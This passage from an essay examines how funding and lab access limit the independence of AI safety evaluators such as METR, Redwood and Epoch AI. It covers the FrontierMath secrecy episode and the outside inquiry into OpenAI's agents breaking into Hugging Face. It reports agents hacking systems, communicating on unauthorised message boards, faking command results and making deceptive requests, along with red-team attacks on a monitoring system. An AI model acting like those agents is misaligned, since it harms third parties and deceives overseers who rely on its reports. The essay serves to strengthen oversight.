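Coefficient responds to concerns about concentration by saying that it is bringing in other donors. Tuna says it changed its name to mark its new role as "an explicitly multidonor organization". It can also point to Redwood, which it funded for years and whose chief scientist then helped to investigate OpenAI's worst known safety failure. These are good replies to the charge that one couple controls the field, but they don't address the link to share prices, which could become stronger if the new donors made their money from AI.

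### When the main donor leaves

Suppose an organisation spends $20 million a year, with $16 million (80%) coming from one donor and $4 million from others. It has $30 million in reserve, enough to cover 18 months' spending. If the main donor leaves, the organisation's survival depends on what else happens.

| What else happens | Yearly gap | Reserves last |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | $16 million | 22.5 months |
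| The other donors leave too | $20 million | 18 months |
| The organisation cuts spending by a quarter at once | $11 million | About 33 months |
| The reserves were in AI shares and have just halved | $16 million | About 11 months |

In practice the organisation would have less time, because good researchers would start leaving long before the money ran out. Redundancy payments of $4 million would also shorten its time in the first case by three months. Still, 22 months is enough to publish an unwelcome report and look for another donor, whereas with three months' reserves it would have less than four months.

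An endowment is a fund that an organisation invests so that it can pay for its work from the returns. At a payout of 4% a year, replacing the donor's annual $16 million would take an endowment of $400 million, equal to 25 years of the donor's gifts. Resolution's entire $160 million would produce only $6.4 million a year.

A permanent endowment also seems a poor fit for researchers who think the dangerous period may come within a few years. A fund that earned 4% and was spent down over ten years would need only about $130 million. If the donor instead promised two years' notice, it would pay at most $32 million after deciding to leave, and the organisation would have almost four years to adjust, counting its reserves.

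### Other sources of money

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One large donor | Quick decisions on large sums | One change of mind can remove most of the budget |
| Several donors | The organisation can afford to lose one | They may own the same shares or follow each other's advice |
| Gifts from AI companies | They can go through a fund that someone else runs | The fund may avoid research that could cost it the next gift |
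| Government | It doesn't depend on rich individuals | Ministers can change their priorities |
| Customers | With enough of them, none is essential | The largest may be labs that the organisation tests |
| Endowment | No donor can withdraw it | It is very expensive, and a weak board may face no outside pressure |

OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, a British fund for outside researchers, is a fairly safe kind of company money. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI commits $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the fund, which totals more than £27 million. OpenAI says the money doesn't influence how the fund selects projects, and experts had already reviewed many of the proposals.

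The people who run the fund are in a different position because OpenAI supplies about a fifth of its money. They might hesitate to back a project that would embarrass OpenAI if they were about to ask it for more. The Health Effects Institute is better protected against this because half its core funding comes from a regulator whose interests differ from the carmakers'.

### METR's rules on money

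METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though AVERI accepts them. Even with these rules, METR secured about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, according to its *Updates*.

Independence makes it harder to compete for staff. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR needs people who understand the labs' latest safety arguments, and those people could often work at a lab instead.

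METR's ban on donations covers a lab's employees but not its investors, and METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR also accepts a large amount of free model use from the labs. It could pay for some of that use, but it can't buy access to models the labs haven't released.

### What a lab can review before publication

The labs' control over METR's reports has loosened over time.

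| When | Work | What the lab controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found |
| November 2025 | Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report |
| Early 2026 | Pilot with several labs | Labs could redact their non-public information but couldn't veto the report |
| October 2026 | Six METR staff inside Anthropic | Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive information |

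*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes the first tests as informal pilots and warns against calling them audits. METR put the 2025 approval rule in a note at the top of the evaluation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) report that the newest arrangement allows METR to publish its findings, except for sensitive details.

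A right of approval may do little damage in a particular case. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the organisation had removed from its report on GPT-5, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that no redaction affected the conclusions. But readers can't check that claim because they can't see the missing text.

Evaluators may also depend on a lab for facts they can't check. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's statement that it hadn't trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR told readers that it hadn't verified this statement.

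### How a refusal can punish a critic

METR lists 15 model evaluations, and the developers cooperated on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone could download. If the American labs stopped cooperating, METR could still test their models after public release, but it would lose early access and most of the inside information that makes its reports unusual.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges also thinks METR is too close to the labs. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally have to decline to audit it.

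So far, no lab is publicly known to have cut METR off for criticism. After METR staff helped investigate OpenAI's agents in August, OpenAI let one of those staff and a Redwood employee spend three weeks attacking its monitoring system. The two published several new vulnerabilities in October. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible choices, although the access falls short of what Sam Altman had pledged. However, OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact, for reasons that remain disputed.

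This record is encouraging, but METR is the best-known evaluator, and journalists would notice if a lab excluded it. A lab might just stop replying to a new organisation's emails. Outsiders also can't tell whether evaluators have toned down a report to avoid being excluded.

METR's secrecy rules could make a refusal of access harder to notice. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information into six levels, and staff refer to unreleased models by code names such as "playful-panda". They may comment on labs using only public information. The rules also warn them against confirming that METR doesn't have access to something, because a listener could work out what it does have.

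These are sensible precautions for people who handle other companies' secrets, especially since attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026. But if a lab stopped sharing its models, staff couldn't mention it in conversation, and the public would probably have to wait for an official statement. Evaluators could avoid this by getting each lab to agree in advance to let them publish its name and the date of any refusal.

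### The Hugging Face inquiry

The same few people and funders often appear in AI safety research. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood investigated. According to Patel's *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), Cotra had earlier led the technical AI safety programme at Coefficient, Redwood's main donor.

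*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models at the company's expense. OpenAI first planned to give them two days in its offices, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They could talk to staff and read about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning.

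The agreement limited the outside researchers to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the Hugging Face attack. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Nearly all the researchers' records came from 7–13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The researchers also couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had made unavailable to its own researchers as well.

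On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the outside investigators published a 91-page report (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI could redact the outside report. According to the copy on Redwood Research's website, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand and didn't check its claims.

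Their report contained plenty that OpenAI might have preferred to keep private. For example, agents had faked the results of commands they ran in more than 7% of the records. But the investigators had so much to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. In one case, an AI reader described an agent's deceptive request without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators caught that mistake, but they couldn't have checked everything by hand.

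Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* disagreed about whether to call the investigation independent. One wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense" because OpenAI set the terms and could refuse access next time. Another thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they couldn't examine how the agents' cooperation began. Others were glad to have more than the company's own account.

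The investigators seem to have been right to accept. If they had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's 37 pages, because nobody else had the records. But the report is independent evidence only on the questions that OpenAI allowed. It can't support a claim that outsiders checked OpenAI's safeguards, and the investigators said so.

METR had described a better inquiry in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour, among other things. The investigators could do neither. With that access, they might have been able to explain why the agents behaved as they did.

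### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI learned in 2025 how damaging a secret funding agreement can be. In November 2024 it had released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch revealed in its paper that OpenAI had supported the project only after this announcement.

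In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train its models on them.

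There is no evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored only about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported, but OpenAI had used a different version and more computing power. The secrecy was still harmful, because readers had assumed that no AI company had seen the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians might have declined to help if they had known who was paying.

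Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and prepared a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see. It now promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. Its list of partners shows that it still works with OpenAI, including on a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data. Other donors have paid for some later work on the benchmark.

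Epoch was a nonprofit throughout, and by far its largest donor was a foundation, but neither fact helped once it had signed a contract that kept a sponsor secret. Any founder can refuse such a clause, although this may be difficult for a small organisation that needs the money.

### Making funding and access more secure

If labs pay into a common fund and an independent body chooses the evaluators, no lab can reward a lenient evaluator with more work. Paying auditors from a central fund was one of the changes that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. The fund still needs the labs to commit money several years ahead, or they can all leave after a bad report. An insurer could also contribute, to balance the labs' interest in reassuring results.

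Organisations could disclose more about their dependence on donors and labs at almost no cost, although this wouldn't make them independent. They could publish their largest donor's share of income, the value of any free computing and the terms on which labs give them access to models. Readers would have learned much more from FAR.AI's list of five supporters if it had given each one's share of funding.

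Outside testers also need legal protection. AI companies' terms of use often forbid people to attack a model's safeguards, which safety testers have to do. A company can close a tester's account or threaten to sue. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish research done in good faith. A law would protect testers better, because a company can withdraw its promise, but neither would give them access to a model before release.

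Governments would have to require access to stop AI companies from withdrawing it. Dario Amodei has compared evaluators embedded in these companies to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove their supervisors. The European Union has come closest to requiring access. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes the EU's AI Office as the first regulator with binding authority over frontier AI, from August 2026. The AI Act also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and METR already has a contract to advise the AI Office.

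Experts who got access this way would depend on the Commission instead of the lab. That is safer as long as the Commission wants the truth, but the Commission could choose agreeable experts or keep their findings secret. A law could reduce this risk by setting the conditions for an inquiry in advance. One reader of the Hugging Face report suggested powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. An airline can't limit which days the board examines or stop it from inspecting the aircraft.
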